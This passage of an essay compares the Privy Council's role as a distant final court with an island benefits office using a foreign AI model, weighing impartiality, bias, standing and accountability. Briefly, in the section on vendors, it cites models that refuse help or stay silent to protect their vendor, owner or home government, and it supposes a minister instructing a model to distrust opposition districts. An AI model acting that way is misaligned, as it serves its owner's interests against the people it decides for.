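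The ruling is weak evidence that distance freed the London judges from Canadian prejudice, because Britain was no fairer to women in this respect. In 1922 a committee of the House of Lords had refused to let a woman with an inherited title take a seat in the House, and no woman sat there until 1958. Sankey had become Lord Chancellor only four months before the ruling, after a change of government in Britain, and a different set of London judges might well have agreed with the Canadian ones.

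### Prisoners and an opposition politician

Earl Pratt and Ivan Morgan, the two Jamaicans whose case the Privy Council decided in 1993, had been under sentence of death since 1979. Officials had read them execution warrants three times, and each time a late reprieve saved them. The Jamaican government argued that much of the delay came from the men's own appeals and petitions. The judges answered that a prisoner will naturally use every appeal the law allows, and that a state that wants to keep the death penalty must hear those appeals quickly. To rule this way, they overruled the Privy Council's own 1982 decision in another Jamaican case.

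At the time of the ruling, 105 prisoners had waited on Jamaica's death row for more than five years. Hanging was popular, so a politician had little to gain by helping them. The distance defence is most convincing in cases like this, where the people who need protection have almost no influence over local politics. But in 2011 Jamaica's parliament undid the result by amending the constitution so that delay alone would no longer make an execution unlawful.

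In Singapore the Privy Council protected a politician from his own government. J. B. Jeyaretnam won a by-election in 1981 and became the first opposition member of parliament in more than a decade. In 1986 the courts convicted him of making a false declaration about his party's accounts, and he lost his seat as a result. The following year they struck him off as a lawyer. He could appeal to the Privy Council only against being struck off. In 1988 it restored his right to practise and concluded that he was innocent of the original charges and had suffered "a grievous injustice".

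Singapore's government could not promote, transfer or dismiss the judges who wrote this. But the president refused Jeyaretnam a pardon, so his conviction stood, and parliament restricted the appeals those judges could hear. In 1989 it ended appeals to London in lawyers' disciplinary cases and allowed them in civil cases only if both sides agreed. In 1994 it ended them altogether. Ministers spoke of national independence, perhaps sincerely, but the first restrictions came within months of the ruling and covered the kind of appeal that Jeyaretnam had won.

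### Savings clauses and the mandatory death penalty

Savings clauses protect laws that predate a constitution from challenge under its guarantees of rights. In Barbados the cut-off date was 30 November 1966, when the country became independent. The law that made death the only sentence for murder dated from 1868, so the clause covered it. Judges could have struck down the same law if parliament had passed it in 1967.

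The clauses became important in 2002, when the Privy Council held that a mandatory death sentence is inhuman because the judge cannot consider the offender's circumstances. Thomas explains that the result then varied by country because the clauses were worded differently. In Saint Lucia and in Saint Kitts and Nevis, the clause protected an old law only so far as it "authorised" a punishment. The judges reasoned that a law can authorise hanging without requiring it, so trial judges there could then choose the sentence. Barbados and Trinidad and Tobago had broader clauses that protected the old law as a whole.

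| Year | Case | Country | Court and vote | Could death remain mandatory? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2003 | *Roodal* | Trinidad and Tobago | Privy Council, 3–2 | No |
| 2004 | *Boyce* and *Matthew* | Barbados; Trinidad and Tobago | Privy Council, 5–4 | Yes |
| 2004 | *Watson* | Jamaica | Privy Council | No, because the law was not an old one |
| 2018 | *Nervais* | Barbados | Caribbean Court of Justice | No |
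| 2022 | *Chandler* | Trinidad and Tobago | Privy Council, 9–0 | Yes |

In countries with the broader savings clause, judges disagreed about how it fitted with another provision, which required courts to read old laws with whatever changes would bring them into line with the new constitution. The majority in *Roodal* used this provision to turn a mandatory death sentence into a maximum sentence. The majority in *Boyce* answered that because the savings clause protected the old law, the law could not conflict with the constitution, and judges had no power to change it.

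The Caribbean Court of Justice took the opposite approach in *Nervais*. It read the savings clause narrowly and held that judges must first adapt an old law to the constitution. Rose quotes the court's president, Sir Dennis Byron, as writing that savings clauses left colonial punishments "caught in a time warp". The court also found it ironic that England had long ago abandoned the rules that Caribbean judges supposedly had to keep.

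In *Chandler* the Privy Council conceded that the mandatory penalty would often be unjust but held that only Trinidad's parliament could remove it. Writing in Counsel, a magazine for barristers, the lawyer Leonardo Raznovich objects that the ruling preserves every colonial law that a broad savings clause covers, including laws against gay people. He also accuses the court of rigging the 2004 cases, citing the memoirs of Lord Millett, who dissented in *Roodal*, as evidence that someone chose the enlarged panel to secure the result. If that is true, the London court had internal politics that people in the Caribbean could not easily see.

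A reply in Counsel points out that elected Caribbean politicians negotiated these constitutions and that Trinidad and Tobago deliberately re-enacted its savings clause more than a decade after independence. On this view, the judges were respecting a local choice. But a distant court is supposed to help people whom the local majority won't protect, such as condemned prisoners, and the judges in *Chandler* referred them back to the majority's representatives.

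The 2004 vote also fits the distance defence badly. The eight British judges split evenly, and Edward Zacca, a former chief justice of Jamaica, cast the deciding vote to keep the mandatory penalty. Yet in 2018 a court of mainly Caribbean judges struck the penalty down. Where the judges came from does not predict how they voted, and their views on how far judges may go in changing a written constitution are a better guide.

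The Caribbean Court of Justice may also show that a court can be independent of a government without being as far away as London. In 2018 it heard the case of four transgender women whom Guyana had prosecuted under a colonial law against cross-dressing. The magistrate had told them to go to church, and two higher courts in Guyana had held that the savings clause protected the law. The regional court, which sits in Trinidad, struck down the law.

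### Same-sex marriage in Bermuda and the Cayman Islands

In 2022 the Privy Council took the majority's side in two disputes over same-sex marriage. Bermuda's legislature had offered all couples a domestic partnership with the same legal rights as marriage. The local courts still found its ban on same-sex marriage unconstitutional, but the Privy Council upheld the ban by four to one, with Lord Sales dissenting. In the Cayman Islands, Sir Anthony Smellie, then chief justice and now a member of the Privy Council, had ruled that two women could marry. The Cayman appeal court overturned his decision, and the Privy Council upheld the reversal.

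These cases are nearly the opposite of what the distance defence predicts, because judges in Bermuda and Cayman were ready to protect a minority and the outsiders stopped them. The contrast is imperfect, since small territories often bring in British judges for their own appeal courts. But the pattern has appeared elsewhere. In 2007 the Privy Council reversed a Trinidadian ruling that an equality law must cover sexual orientation, and Counsel contributor Raznovich argues that the Privy Council has never advanced gay rights in the Caribbean. In 2025 a local judge in Saint Lucia struck down laws against gay sex that the country's own parliament had passed in 2005.

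The court's defenders deny that it tries to please Caribbean governments. The reply in Counsel notes that in 2023 the court gave citizenship to the children of unmarried Bahamian fathers over the government's objection. The same year, the court refused to let Trinidad's government extend the terms of sitting local councillors.

Distance may nevertheless make judges cautious about questions of value. British judges who strike down a Bermudian law have to expect accusations of imposing foreign morals, which Bermudian judges would not face. In a New Zealand case about libelling politicians, the Privy Council accepted that local judges were "much better placed" to assess the country's public interest. Such deference is welcome when a country wants its own rules on fishing or house-building, but a minority that hopes to overturn a popular law needs a less deferential judge.

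### When Britain is on the other side

All these disputes were between people in the same country, so London had little stake in who won. Baragwanath thinks British judges served New Zealand well "where there is no conflict of interest or difference in culture". In September 2026 Jamaica brought British judges a matter with an obvious conflict of interest.

Jamaica's petition asked King Charles, as the country's head of state, to refer three questions to the Privy Council. Two are whether enslaving Africans and transporting them to Jamaica was ever lawful under English law, and whether it broke international law (Ministry of Culture, Gender, Entertainment and Sport, *Jamaica files reparations petition to King*). The third is whether Britain now owes a remedy (Tobin, Reuters). The act that set up the court in 1833 lets the monarch refer such questions for an opinion. On 22 September, Olivia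 Grange, Jamaica's culture minister, told parliament that the king had referred the questions (Jamaica Observer, *King Charles responds to Jamaica’s reparations petition; refers matter to Privy Council*, 2026).

The king has a conflict too. He normally acts on his ministers' advice, and a September editorial in the Jamaica Gleaner (2026) observed that his Jamaican ministers wanted the referral while his British ministers might claim an interest in preventing it. After he made the referral, the Jamaica Gleaner's *Collision of crowns* (2026) said nobody knew what constitutional advice he had sought or received. The British government calls slavery "abhorrent" but rejects reparations and an apology, according to ABC News' *Jamaica celebrates that its reparations case against Britain referred to final appeals* (2026).

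The judges are independent of that government and often rule against it. But they are citizens of the country that would have to pay, and Jamaica has offered to help other Caribbean states bring similar petitions. Baragwanath gives an example of a case in which British interests were at stake. Britain had expelled the people of the Chagos Islands in the Indian Ocean to make way for an American air base. In 2008 a majority of Britain's highest court upheld an order that kept them from returning. Lord Hoffmann wrote that, in a conflict with a colony, the Crown may "prefer the interests of the United Kingdom". Two judges dissented, and all five lower-court judges had sided with the islanders, so British judges do not automatically favour Britain.

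Jamaica may have good reasons to ask a British court anyway. Britain would find it hard to dismiss that court's opinion as biased if it favoured Jamaica, but could easily object to Caribbean judges, whose countries stand to gain. Grange called Jamaica's slow progress towards becoming a republic a "blessing in disguise", since only countries that keep the king can petition him. But if the judges find for Britain, few Jamaicans are likely to accept that their distance from Jamaica made them fair.

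### A model without cousins

A foreign model in the benefits office has no relatives on the island and no career for a minister to threaten. Like a judge in London, it would have no stake in village feuds. But Singapore's government could not instruct the judges who heard Jeyaretnam's appeal, while a minister could instruct the model if his own staff write its prompts. They could tell it to treat claims from an opposition district as suspicious. A model might refuse that order, but a request for extra checks on "informal settlements" looks harmless and could have the same effect.

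Local favouritism can also return through the official who reviews the model's decisions. If he has several hundred to check each day, he may look closely only at cases involving people he knows, and so correct mistaken refusals for his friends but not for strangers. To keep the impartiality of a model trained elsewhere, the office would have to record every change to the model's instructions and every decision an official overrules, and let someone outside the ministry inspect the record.

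A model may also bring its own prejudices. Hofmann and colleagues found that models that praised Black people when asked about them directly still gave harsher sentences to speakers of African American English. Wightman and colleagues found that European Muslims agreed less with models' opinions than any other social group they studied did. Members of a Muslim minority on the island might avoid being judged by a hostile neighbour but still be judged by a system whose assumptions about families differ from their own.

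Some people who expect unfair treatment from officials seem more open to machines. In *Representative Bureaucracy and Attitudes Toward Automated Decision Making*, Susan Miller and Lael Keiser (2021) describe an American survey experiment on traffic enforcement. Black participants viewed automated cameras more favourably, compared with police officers, when they saw a police force without Black officers. As with the Protestants who preferred London, the outsider's appeal depended on who the local decision-makers were.

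But distrust of people does not always lead to trust in machines. In *Who Is Included in Human Perceptions of AI?*, Min Kyung Lee and Katherine Rich (2021) asked Americans about skin-cancer screening by a doctor or an AI. Participants who trusted the medical system preferred the doctor. Black participants with a strong distrust of the system trusted the AI about as little as the doctor, perhaps because they saw the AI as a product of the same system. Both studies predate today's language models, and neither used a system from another country, so they are only indirect evidence about a minority on a small island.

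### Whose interests a vendor serves

An AI company has no stake in most hardship claims, just as London had no stake in a New Zealand mortgage, but it does have a stake in its own business. The refusal of o3-mini to help with rules for OpenAI, Grok 3's instruction about Musk and DeepSeek's silence on Tiananmen Square each protected the vendor, its owner or its home government. An island that used one of these models to help draft its AI rules, or to assess a complaint against the vendor's country, would be in much the same position as Jamaica in the reparations case.

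A judge who owns shares in a company must normally disclose them or withdraw from the company's case. A buyer of AI has no comparable protection, and may not know what instructions the vendor has added. Asking models from rival countries the same question would help, because an American company has no reason to protect the Chinese government. But it would not reveal assumptions that the models share, such as their lean towards self-expression values.

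### One bias in every case

Even a small bias can do more harm in a model than in an office full of people. Suppose 1,000 members of a minority file deserving claims, and ten officials take 100 each. Eight officials are fair, but two are prejudiced and refuse half the claims they handle, more or less at random. Together they turn away 100 people. A model that wrongly refuses one in ten of the same claims also turns away 100 people, so the two systems look equally unfair.

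If those 100 people try again with officials, each has a one-in-five chance of meeting a prejudiced one, who will refuse half the time, so about 10 people fail twice. If the model refused the first claims because of something on the forms, such as an address or an unusual family arrangement, and it treats the same form the same way each time, all 100 fail again. They would also fail in the next town if its office rented the same model.

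But a consistent bias is easier to find and correct. Proving that an official is prejudiced can take years of records, and he may behave well while someone is watching. A tester can give a model hundreds of pairs of claims that are identical except for the claimant's name, religion or district, and compare the answers in an afternoon. If the test reveals a bias, one change could correct it for everyone. The tester still has to know which differences to try, and an outsider who had never heard of the island's informal fostering would not think to include the grandmother's claim.

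## The case that decisions about values belong to members

The knowledge version of the membership claim holds that members should decide about their community's values because they understand local life better than outsiders do. For example, an islander testing the model would think of the grandmother's claim at once, because everyone on the island knows a family like hers. The standing version holds that members are entitled to decide even if an outsider would decide just as well.

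People often claim both that outsiders lack the knowledge to decide and that they lack the standing to, and the difference hardly matters until the outsider learns. Suppose the vendor's staff spend a year on the island, record how families foster children, and retrain the model until it agrees with the islanders on 99 of every 100 disputed households. Little then remains of the objection about knowledge, but the islanders could still object that the model has no standing to decide, just as a voter would object if a polling firm that could predict her vote with 99% accuracy offered to cast it for her.

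Training may never fully capture a community's values. Schmer-Galunder argues that developers can't simply extract values from people's behaviour, because values form through social life and keep changing. A measure that captures a value today may be wrong in ten years. But an outdated model needs newer information, which islanders can supply without deciding anything. The Cook Islands chiefs did much the same in the tuna case, when they described their customs and judges in London decided what followed from them.

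### Scott's change of argument

The Canadian law professor F. R. Scott made each version of the argument at different times. After the New Deal rulings of 1937, he complained that the London judges were "too remote, too little trained in our law, too casually selected". Better training and selection could have fixed much of that. Ten years later he raised an objection that no reform in London could have removed.

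The Supreme Court of Canada held by four to two that the national parliament could pass a 1939 bill to end all Canadian appeals to the Privy Council. Ontario, British Columbia and Quebec appealed, so the Privy Council had to rule on whether Canada could end appeals to it. It put off the case until after the war, and in 1947 Lord Jowitt, Britain's Lord Chancellor, answered that Canada could. He called it "a prime element in the self-government of the Dominion" that Canada could make its law uniform "through its own courts of justice". His objection to the alternative was not that the tribunal judged badly but that citizens could turn to one in whose constitution the country had "no voice".

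In *Abolition of Appeals to the Privy Council* (1947), a symposium in the Canadian Bar Review, Scott welcomed the ruling, although he had political reasons to want to keep the London court. He was national chairman of Canada's socialist party, and Britain had just begun what he called "a great socialist experiment". In Canada he saw attacks on unions and civil liberties, and two Supreme Court judges had drawn sharp criticism for their part in an espionage investigation. He admitted that people might reasonably wonder which court would serve democracy better, but he still thought appeals to London should end. If the Supreme Court proved unfit, Canadians would have to deal with that themselves, because "No one else can do it for us."

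Scott was thus willing to accept rulings he would dislike so that Canadians would be the ones making them. Most politicians who demanded their own courts never had to show this willingness, because they expected those courts to agree with them.

### Saunders in Nassau

In *The Fear of Cutting the Umbilical Cord*, Saunders (2010) made the Caribbean case to an audience in the Bahamas, which still sends its appeals to London. He was a judge of the Caribbean Court of Justice and told his listeners to be sceptical of his views because his court stood to gain the work.

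Most of his own argument was about knowledge. He said that judges once mainly settled disputes between two parties, for which skill and learning were enough. Bills of rights now require them to rule on equality, religion and free speech, and even able judges may go wrong on these questions if they lack "an intimate understanding of that nation's realities".

Saunders showed that the London judges often agreed with him. In a Cayman divorce case, they left the division of property to local judges who knew local conditions. In a libel case against Basdeo Panday, a former prime minister of Trinidad and Tobago, they deferred so completely to the local court that Saunders thought Panday never got the review he was owed. But they followed no consistent rule. In 2007 they reversed the Trinidadian ruling on sexual orientation, although Lord Bingham urged his colleagues to respect the local judges'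 unanimous view. Deference doesn't really solve the problem anyway, because the more the London judges defer on local values, the less an appeal to them adds.

Saunders quoted other Caribbean lawyers to make the argument about standing. Telford Georges, a senior judge, called it "a compromise of sovereignty" to keep a court whose members the region had no say in appointing. Francis Alexis, then Grenada's attorney general, said that a man who keeps insisting on going to London for justice lacks respect for himself and his people. Dame Janice Pereira and Sir Anthony Smellie have since joined the London bench and bring some of the local knowledge that Saunders found missing, but their appointment does not resolve the objections Georges and Alexis raised.

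### Why standing might matter

Georges and Alexis asserted that members are entitled to decide, but offered little argument for it. Philosophers have tried to supply one, most directly Lea Ypi in *What's Wrong with Colonialism*. Colonisers killed, robbed and enslaved people, but Ypi asks what would be wrong with colonial rule even if it were benign. Her argument, which does not assume that every nation needs its own state or that anyone has a right to territory, runs roughly as follows.

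1. When separate political groups meet and their claims conflict, they have a duty to agree on common rules.
2. The rules are fair only if both groups take part in making them as equals.
3. An offer of common rules that one side can impose by force is really a threat, so the other side must be free to refuse.
4. Colonial powers imposed their rule without real consent, and usually went on treating the colonised as inferiors.
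5. Colonial rule was therefore wrong in itself, however well the colonisers governed.

A signature does not always mean consent. Ypi, following Immanuel Kant, rejects contracts that exploit one side's ignorance. In the English text of the Treaty of Waitangi, Māori chiefs gave up "all the rights and powers of Sovereignty", but in the Māori text they gave up only the government of their land and kept the full exercise of their chieftainship.

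This argument applies fairly directly to the Privy Council, since Britain set it up without asking the colonies. It applies less well to the benefits office, because nobody forced the island to rent a model, and the vendor could say that it sells software and governs no one. Ypi's point about contracts is more useful here. A government that does not know which norms come with a model has agreed to less than its signature suggests. But the vendor may not know either, in which case it has not exploited anyone's ignorance.

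The political philosopher Anna Stilz also rejects nationalism, arguing that a state that favours one culture treats its other citizens as having a smaller stake in it. In *Territorial Sovereignty* (2019) she discusses the Allied occupation of Germany after 1945. Suppose the Americans had governed their zone justly and then annexed it, giving the Germans there full civil rights. Many people would think the annexation still wronged the Germans, and bad government could not be the reason.

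Stilz argues that because states use force and shape people's whole lives, people have a strong interest in being able to see their institutions as something they make together. If a group is willing to govern itself and can do so with basic justice, outsiders who rule it damage that interest, even if they rule well. They should therefore leave the group to govern itself.

Stilz's argument has two limits when used against the Privy Council. A group that denies some of its members basic rights has a weaker claim to be left alone. Her view also makes rightful authority depend partly on acceptance, so she would have much less to object to if most people on an island regarded the Privy Council as their own court.

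Ritwik Agrawal and Allen Buchanan dispute these accounts of colonialism, arguing that its fundamental wrong is the denial of autonomy to the colonised. *What's (Fundamentally or Per Se) Wrong with Colonialism* replies that Ypi and Stilz had asked a narrower question, about what makes colonialism wrong as such. That narrower question is the relevant one for a court whose judges were able and mostly well-meaning.

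The competence defence rests on Raz's test of whether people do better by following an authority. In *Legitimacy, Democracy, and Razian Authority*, the legal philosopher Scott Hershovitz (2003) argues against this test in four steps.

1. Raz's test looks at what an authority decides and ignores how it decides.
2. That is fine for a doctor or a guitar teacher, because patients and pupils only need advice that works.
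3. People reasonably care how a government decides, and they object to decisions behind closed doors even when the decisions are good.
4. Raz's test is therefore inadequate for political authority.

The argument depends mostly on its third step. Hershovitz defends it by pointing out that moral experts are much harder to identify than medical ones, so respecting people as equals means letting them take part. Taking part also gives them some control over decisions that organise their lives. Ideally, members of a democracy bind themselves, much as a football team decides together which tournament to enter. An outsider's decision can't do that, however good it is. David Rondel, in *Raz on Authority and Democracy*, argues more cautiously that democratic authority depends at least partly on the morality of its procedures.

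A follower of Raz could reply that this supports local parliaments better than local courts. Jamaicans would not elect the judges of a Jamaican final court, and judges everywhere deliberate in private. Jamaica's parliament also undid the *Pratt and Morgan* ruling while the country was still sending appeals to London. By the same reasoning, if the island's parliament defined "household" in the statute, it would make the value judgement itself, and a foreign model that applied the definition would take little away from the islanders. But no definition covers every family. If a godparent makes a claim that the statute doesn't cover, whoever decides it is in effect adding to the law.

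### Decolonial criticism of AI

Decolonial writers argue that colonial habits of rule outlasted the colonies and that the AI industry repeats some of them. In her 2026 article, Schmer-Galunder uses the German word *Deutungshoheit*, or interpretive sovereignty, for the power to say what things mean. She argues that machine-learning researchers now hold this power over values, although technical skill does not qualify anyone to interpret another society. She wants to return it to the affected communities. She acknowledges that her own discipline, anthropology, classified peoples for colonial administrators and took decades to face the consequences, and she thinks AI research is roughly where anthropology was in 1920.

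The experts Oguine and colleagues interviewed in 2026 made similar complaints. One called it "a colonial practice" to apply your own ethics to a culture you know nothing about. A Ghanaian technologist said that platforms ignore local views and laws on nudity because "they bring their own rules". Some complaints were about gaps in knowledge. For example, a Kenyan participant wanted a chatbot that answers in Swahili, which several developers have already supplied. But most of the proposals were about who gets to decide. Participants wanted communities to control their own data and write the rules for AI jointly with developers, and did not think consultation was enough.

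Earlier writers pushed the comparison with empire further. Nick Couldry and Ulises Mejias argued in 2019 that companies take data much as colonisers took land and minerals. The likeness is loose, because a writer still has her text after a company copies it, while a farmer who loses her land can't farm it. By Ypi's definition, colonialism also involves one people subjugating another, which selling software does not. But the critics don't need the comparison to argue their main point, that a few companies decide how AI systems will treat people who had no part in the decision.

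### Jamaican or Caribbean?

The standing version of the argument, that members should decide, does not define who the members are. Jamaica's government and opposition both now talk of replacing the Privy Council, but they disagree about which community the new court should belong to.

In June 2026 Delroy Chuck, the minister for legal and constitutional affairs, told parliament that he preferred a Jamaican final court. According to the editorial *Chuck, CCJ and Sir Shridath* (Jamaica Gleaner, 2026), he also implied that Sir Shridath Ramphal, a champion of Caribbean unity, had seen the Caribbean Court of Justice as a way to revive the West Indies Federation, which collapsed in 1962 after Jamaica left. In October Chuck said the government's position was that the final court should be of Jamaican design and not external (*Final court should be Jamaican, not Caribbean*, Jamaica Observer, 2026).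 He accused the opposition of using the regional court to delay constitutional reform. Within days the opposition leader, Mark Golding, replied that Jamaica had no alternative to the regional court (*There is no alternative to the CCJ, says Golding*, Jamaica Observer, 2026).

Chuck cares about who sets up the final court, and he does not object to foreign judges. He told parliament that he wouldn't mind if five Caribbean judges sat on it, "but it must be a Jamaican final court". He does not consider the regional court Jamaican, even though its president, Winston Anderson, is. Jamaica would share control of that court with its neighbours, and an independent commission appoints most of the judges. Saunders praised such arrangements for keeping politicians out, but they also leave Jamaican voters with little say over who the judges are.

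A vote can't easily settle who the members are, because someone must first decide who may vote. As the lawyer Ivor Jennings wrote in 1956, "the people cannot decide until somebody decides who are the people". Hershovitz says that a theory of democratic authority must answer this question, but leaves it open. Stilz would look for a group whose members want to govern themselves together. Jamaica's exit from the federation suggests that the group is Jamaica, but its decision in 2001 to help found the regional court suggests that Jamaicans were willing to share at least a court.

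Doubts about the regional court's conduct have complicated the argument. In August 2026 a Trinidadian newspaper reported that some of the court's judges had complained of dictatorial management. Tom Tavares-Finson, the president of Jamaica's Senate, said it would be extremely reckless to commit to the court in such turmoil (Jamaica Observer's *Committing to CCJ would be reckless, says Tavares-Finson* (2026)). Mickel Jackson, who runs the advocacy group Jamaicans for Justice, took a position closer to Scott's. Jackson wanted an investigation into leaked emails alleging interference and panel-fixing, but still wanted Jamaica to join (Williams's *JFJ backs CCJ move despite controversy, calls for probe* (2026)).

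Creating a new final court requires a two-thirds majority in both houses, so the government must win over at least one opposition senator. Neither side says it wants appeals to go to London, but they keep going there while the two sides disagree about whose court should replace the Privy Council.

### Members who don't agree

The people who speak for a community often differ from those who apply for its hardship grants. Oguine and colleagues interviewed experts, mostly academics, researchers and people in the technology industry. One, an academic from Bangladesh, said ordinary users "don't really care how the system is working" as long as it is convenient. The members of India's Assembly who wanted their "own judges" in 1949 were chosen by provincial legislators whom only a minority of adults had elected.

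The benefits office has the same problem. Its officials are salaried and usually better educated than the claimants. In Europe, Wightman and colleagues found that models were closer to educated and financially secure people. If the same is true on the island, the officials' idea of a household may be closer to the model's than the grandmother's is. Replacing the model with a local official would then move the decision only part of the way towards her values.

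People who argue that an outside court should not decide questions of value for them may soon hear the same argument from a minority at home. In the 1947 symposium, the lawyer D. M. Gordon objected to Jowitt's remark that Canada's law should be "one and the same for all its citizens", because Canada was a federation whose provinces made their own laws on many subjects. Many people in Quebec feared a court in Ottawa more than one in London. A Māori litigant might likewise see little reason to regard a court in Wellington as her own.

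The arguments for standing also limit majorities. Ypi and Hershovitz both start from equality, so a majority that shuts a minority out of decisions undermines its own case against outsiders. Stilz requires basic justice. But even sound arguments don't protect a minority by themselves, and it may still need a court that the majority does not control.

Laura Valentini has challenged Ypi to say whether colonialism wrongs the colonised as individuals or as a group, and Han van Wietmarschen (2018) takes up the dispute in *The Colonized and the Wrong of Colonialism*. Both answers have problems. If colonialism wrongs individuals, Britain could seemingly have righted the wrong by giving each islander a vote in British elections, even though tens of millions of other voters would always have outnumbered them. If it wrongs the group, someone has to speak for the group, and that is usually its most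 powerful members.

### Could a model be a member?

If the islanders trained a model on their own court records and family histories, they would own it. To be a member of the community in the sense that the arguments for standing require, it would also have to share in the life that the rules govern. Saunders complained that London's judges do not live with the consequences of their rulings. A judge who moved to the island would live with them, but a model would not, because it has no grandchildren and can't lose a grant. The same model could also work for 50 islands at once.

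This doesn't rule out membership by definition. Schmer-Galunder notes that some Indigenous American traditions extend personhood to animals and plants. In 2017 New Zealand's parliament recognised the Whanganui River as a legal person, because local Māori regard it as an ancestor. A community with such traditions could decide to treat an AI system similarly. Schmer-Galunder herself is sceptical of chatbots, which in her view produce words of love and sympathy when nobody is there to feel either.

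The river has two guardians to act for it, one chosen by Māori and one by the Crown. A rented model would also need someone to act for it, and the obvious candidate is the vendor, so the islanders would in practice be giving a foreign company a say in their decisions. Even someone who thinks that an AI could have interests of its own need not give it a say in what a household is, just as countries protect tourists without letting them vote.

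Members who adopt the model may not notice that they are also adopting its assumptions about who belongs to a family. Most tools don't come with such assumptions, so regarding the model as the members' tool may be less safe than it seems.

### Choosing an outsider

In the thirteenth century, many Italian cities hired their chief magistrate, the *podestà*, from another city because they did not trust their own leading families to be fair to each other. He usually served for a year or less, on conditions the city had set. Although he had great power, it would be odd to call him a colonial ruler. A supporter of the foreign model can argue that if the islanders choose it and set its conditions in the same way, its decisions are theirs.

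A Vancouver lawyer who contributed to the 1947 symposium argued that Canada was "big enough to have any court she considers in her best interest", and that leaving the Privy Council just to prove the country had grown up would be a sign of adolescence. Canada could pay its share of the court's costs and send some of its own judges to sit there. Scott thought that keeping the appeal was the adolescent choice, because it showed a "willingness to let some one else make our important decisions". The lawyer saw standing as a right that a country could use to pick a foreign court, while Scott saw it as a responsibility that a country could not hand over. Scott's view seems too strict, since the Italian cities did not stop governing themselves when they hired a *podestà*.

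But a choice can make an outsider's decisions the community's own only if it is a real choice. Most of the Privy Council's jurisdictions inherited it, and failing to leave a court is not the same as choosing it. The grandmother also had no part in choosing the model. A public debate and a vote in the island's parliament would give the model a much better claim to represent the islanders, especially if members had first seen how it handled a few hundred local families.

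Past domination can also distort a choice. Saunders quoted the Barbadian novelist George Lamming, who described colonialism in the Caribbean as a "terror of the mind" that left people unsure of themselves. Caribbean confidence in the Privy Council may partly reflect that history. This argument is risky, because anyone can use it to dismiss a choice they dislike. Saunders still told his audience that the decision was up to the government and people of the Bahamas.

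Even a free and informed choice can be open to objection. Hershovitz agrees with Raz that consenting to a wicked authority does not make it legitimate, just as promising to do something atrocious does not create a duty to do it. If the islanders voted for a model that they knew would cheat a minority, the decision would be their own, but the minority would still have a complaint.

A choice also means less if nobody can reverse it. When a *podestà*'s term ended, the city still had its own notaries and judges. If the island lets its benefits officers go, its parliament can still vote to drop the model, but nobody will be left who knows how to decide claims.

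## The case that a decision-maker must answer to those it judges

A local official who refuses the grandmother's claim must tell her why. She can go to the office and ask him how a boy who sleeps under her roof can belong to someone else's household. A tribunal can overturn the refusal, and the minister can dismiss him if he keeps making bad decisions. So accountability has four parts: giving reasons, facing questions, accepting correction and risking removal.

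A decision-maker can be accountable in some of these ways but not others. A football referee explains little and no player can reverse his penalty, but the league can drop him next season. These forms of accountability also depend on each other. If the refusal letter gives no reason, the grandmother doesn't know what to question and the tribunal has little to check.

### Reasons from London

The Privy Council has long given reasons, but for most of its history it hid disagreement among its judges. Rose traces this to a royal order of 1627, which formalised the custom of delivering a single opinion and keeping the discussion secret. In 1878 Sir Fitzroy Kelly, a judge in the minority in a church case, told the press that he disagreed. The Church Times printed his view of the judgment in capital letters, including the word "INIQUITOUS". A new order that year banned both dissents and separate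 opinions by judges who agreed with the result. The ban ended in 1966, largely through the efforts of Sir Garfield Barwick, Australia's chief justice.

Dissents help the people a court judges, because they show which arguments nearly won. Canadians who objected to the 1937 rulings on Bennett's laws could not tell whether all five judges had agreed. After the 2004 death-penalty ruling, Caribbean lawyers knew that four of the nine judges had rejected it, and could read their reasons. But dissents are still rare at the Privy Council, where the judges published three in the 49 cases they decided in 2024–25.

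Lawyers can challenge a judge's thinking during a hearing, but nobody can question the judges about a ruling afterwards. The most senior judges occasionally appear before a committee of Britain's House of Lords to discuss the UK Supreme Court's work, but Jamaica's parliament has no similar power to summon them. Some judges are happy to explain the London court to outsiders on occasions they choose, as Lord Hodge did in a speech in Malta and Rose did in an Oxford lecture.

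### Who can correct or remove the judges

The Privy Council can correct itself. It held in the 1870s that an earlier decision deserved "great weight" but was not binding, and in 2004 it abandoned *Roodal* within months of deciding it. Parliaments can also correct the court, as New Zealand's did after *Lesa* and Jamaica's did when it amended the constitution to undo *Pratt and Morgan*. But a parliament can do this only for its own country, and reversing a constitutional ruling usually takes more than an ordinary statute.

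Even leaving the court does not immediately undo its rulings. In 2007, two years after Barbados left, the Caribbean Court of Justice held that the Privy Council's old decisions still bound Barbadian courts until the Caribbean court overruled them. It has since departed from the 2004 death-penalty ruling three times in cases from Barbados and Guyana, according to Counsel. Australia's courts, by contrast, decided they were not bound by the old rulings.

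The countries that use the Privy Council have almost no say over who sits on it. Most of its judges sit because they are Justices of the UK Supreme Court. The commission that selects those Justices consults political leaders in Scotland and Wales, but it need not consult anyone in Jamaica or Mauritius. Only Britain's parliament can remove a Justice, by a vote of both houses. Judges from elsewhere in the Empire have been eligible to sit since 1895, and by the 1950s a Canadian judge customarily came for about a month each year. These visits brought in outside experience but gave Canada no control over the rest of the bench.

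These countries can limit the court's work or leave its jurisdiction. In his speech for the Judicial Committee of the Privy Council, Lord Hodge said that states could raise the minimum sum a case must involve, or allow only appeals on points of general public importance. He also called leaving a matter for each state's "democratic judgment". But a country's own constitution may make leaving difficult.

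### How Jamaica failed to leave in 2005

In 2004 Jamaica's parliament passed three laws to replace the Privy Council with the Caribbean Court of Justice. *Independent Jamaica Council for Human Rights Ltd and Others v Marshall-Burnett Case* (Morris, 2019) describes how the laws failed. The constitution protected some provisions more than others. Parliament could change an ordinary provision with a simple majority of its members. To change an "entrenched" one, it needed two-thirds of each house and had to wait about six months. Changing the most protected provisions also required a referendum.

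Because the right of appeal to London was an ordinary constitutional provision, a simple majority in parliament could have abolished it and left Jamaica's own Court of Appeal with the last word. But the government also wanted to place the regional court above the Court of Appeal, whose independence the constitution entrenched. The Independent Jamaica Council for Human Rights and other challengers argued that this would "make a mockery of the Constitution", because a simple majority would be placing the Court of Appeal under a court that lacked the same protection.

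Jamaica's Court of Appeal rejected the challenge, but the judges in London accepted it. They held that parliament should have used the procedure for entrenched provisions because the regional court's protections differed in substance from the existing ones. They did not hold that the regional court was less independent. The law abolishing appeals to London would have been valid alone, but the judges thought it inseparable from the other two, according to a press release by New Zealand supporters of the Privy Council that Scoop (2005) published. The Caribbean Community (CARICOM) called the ruling a significant setback for the new court.

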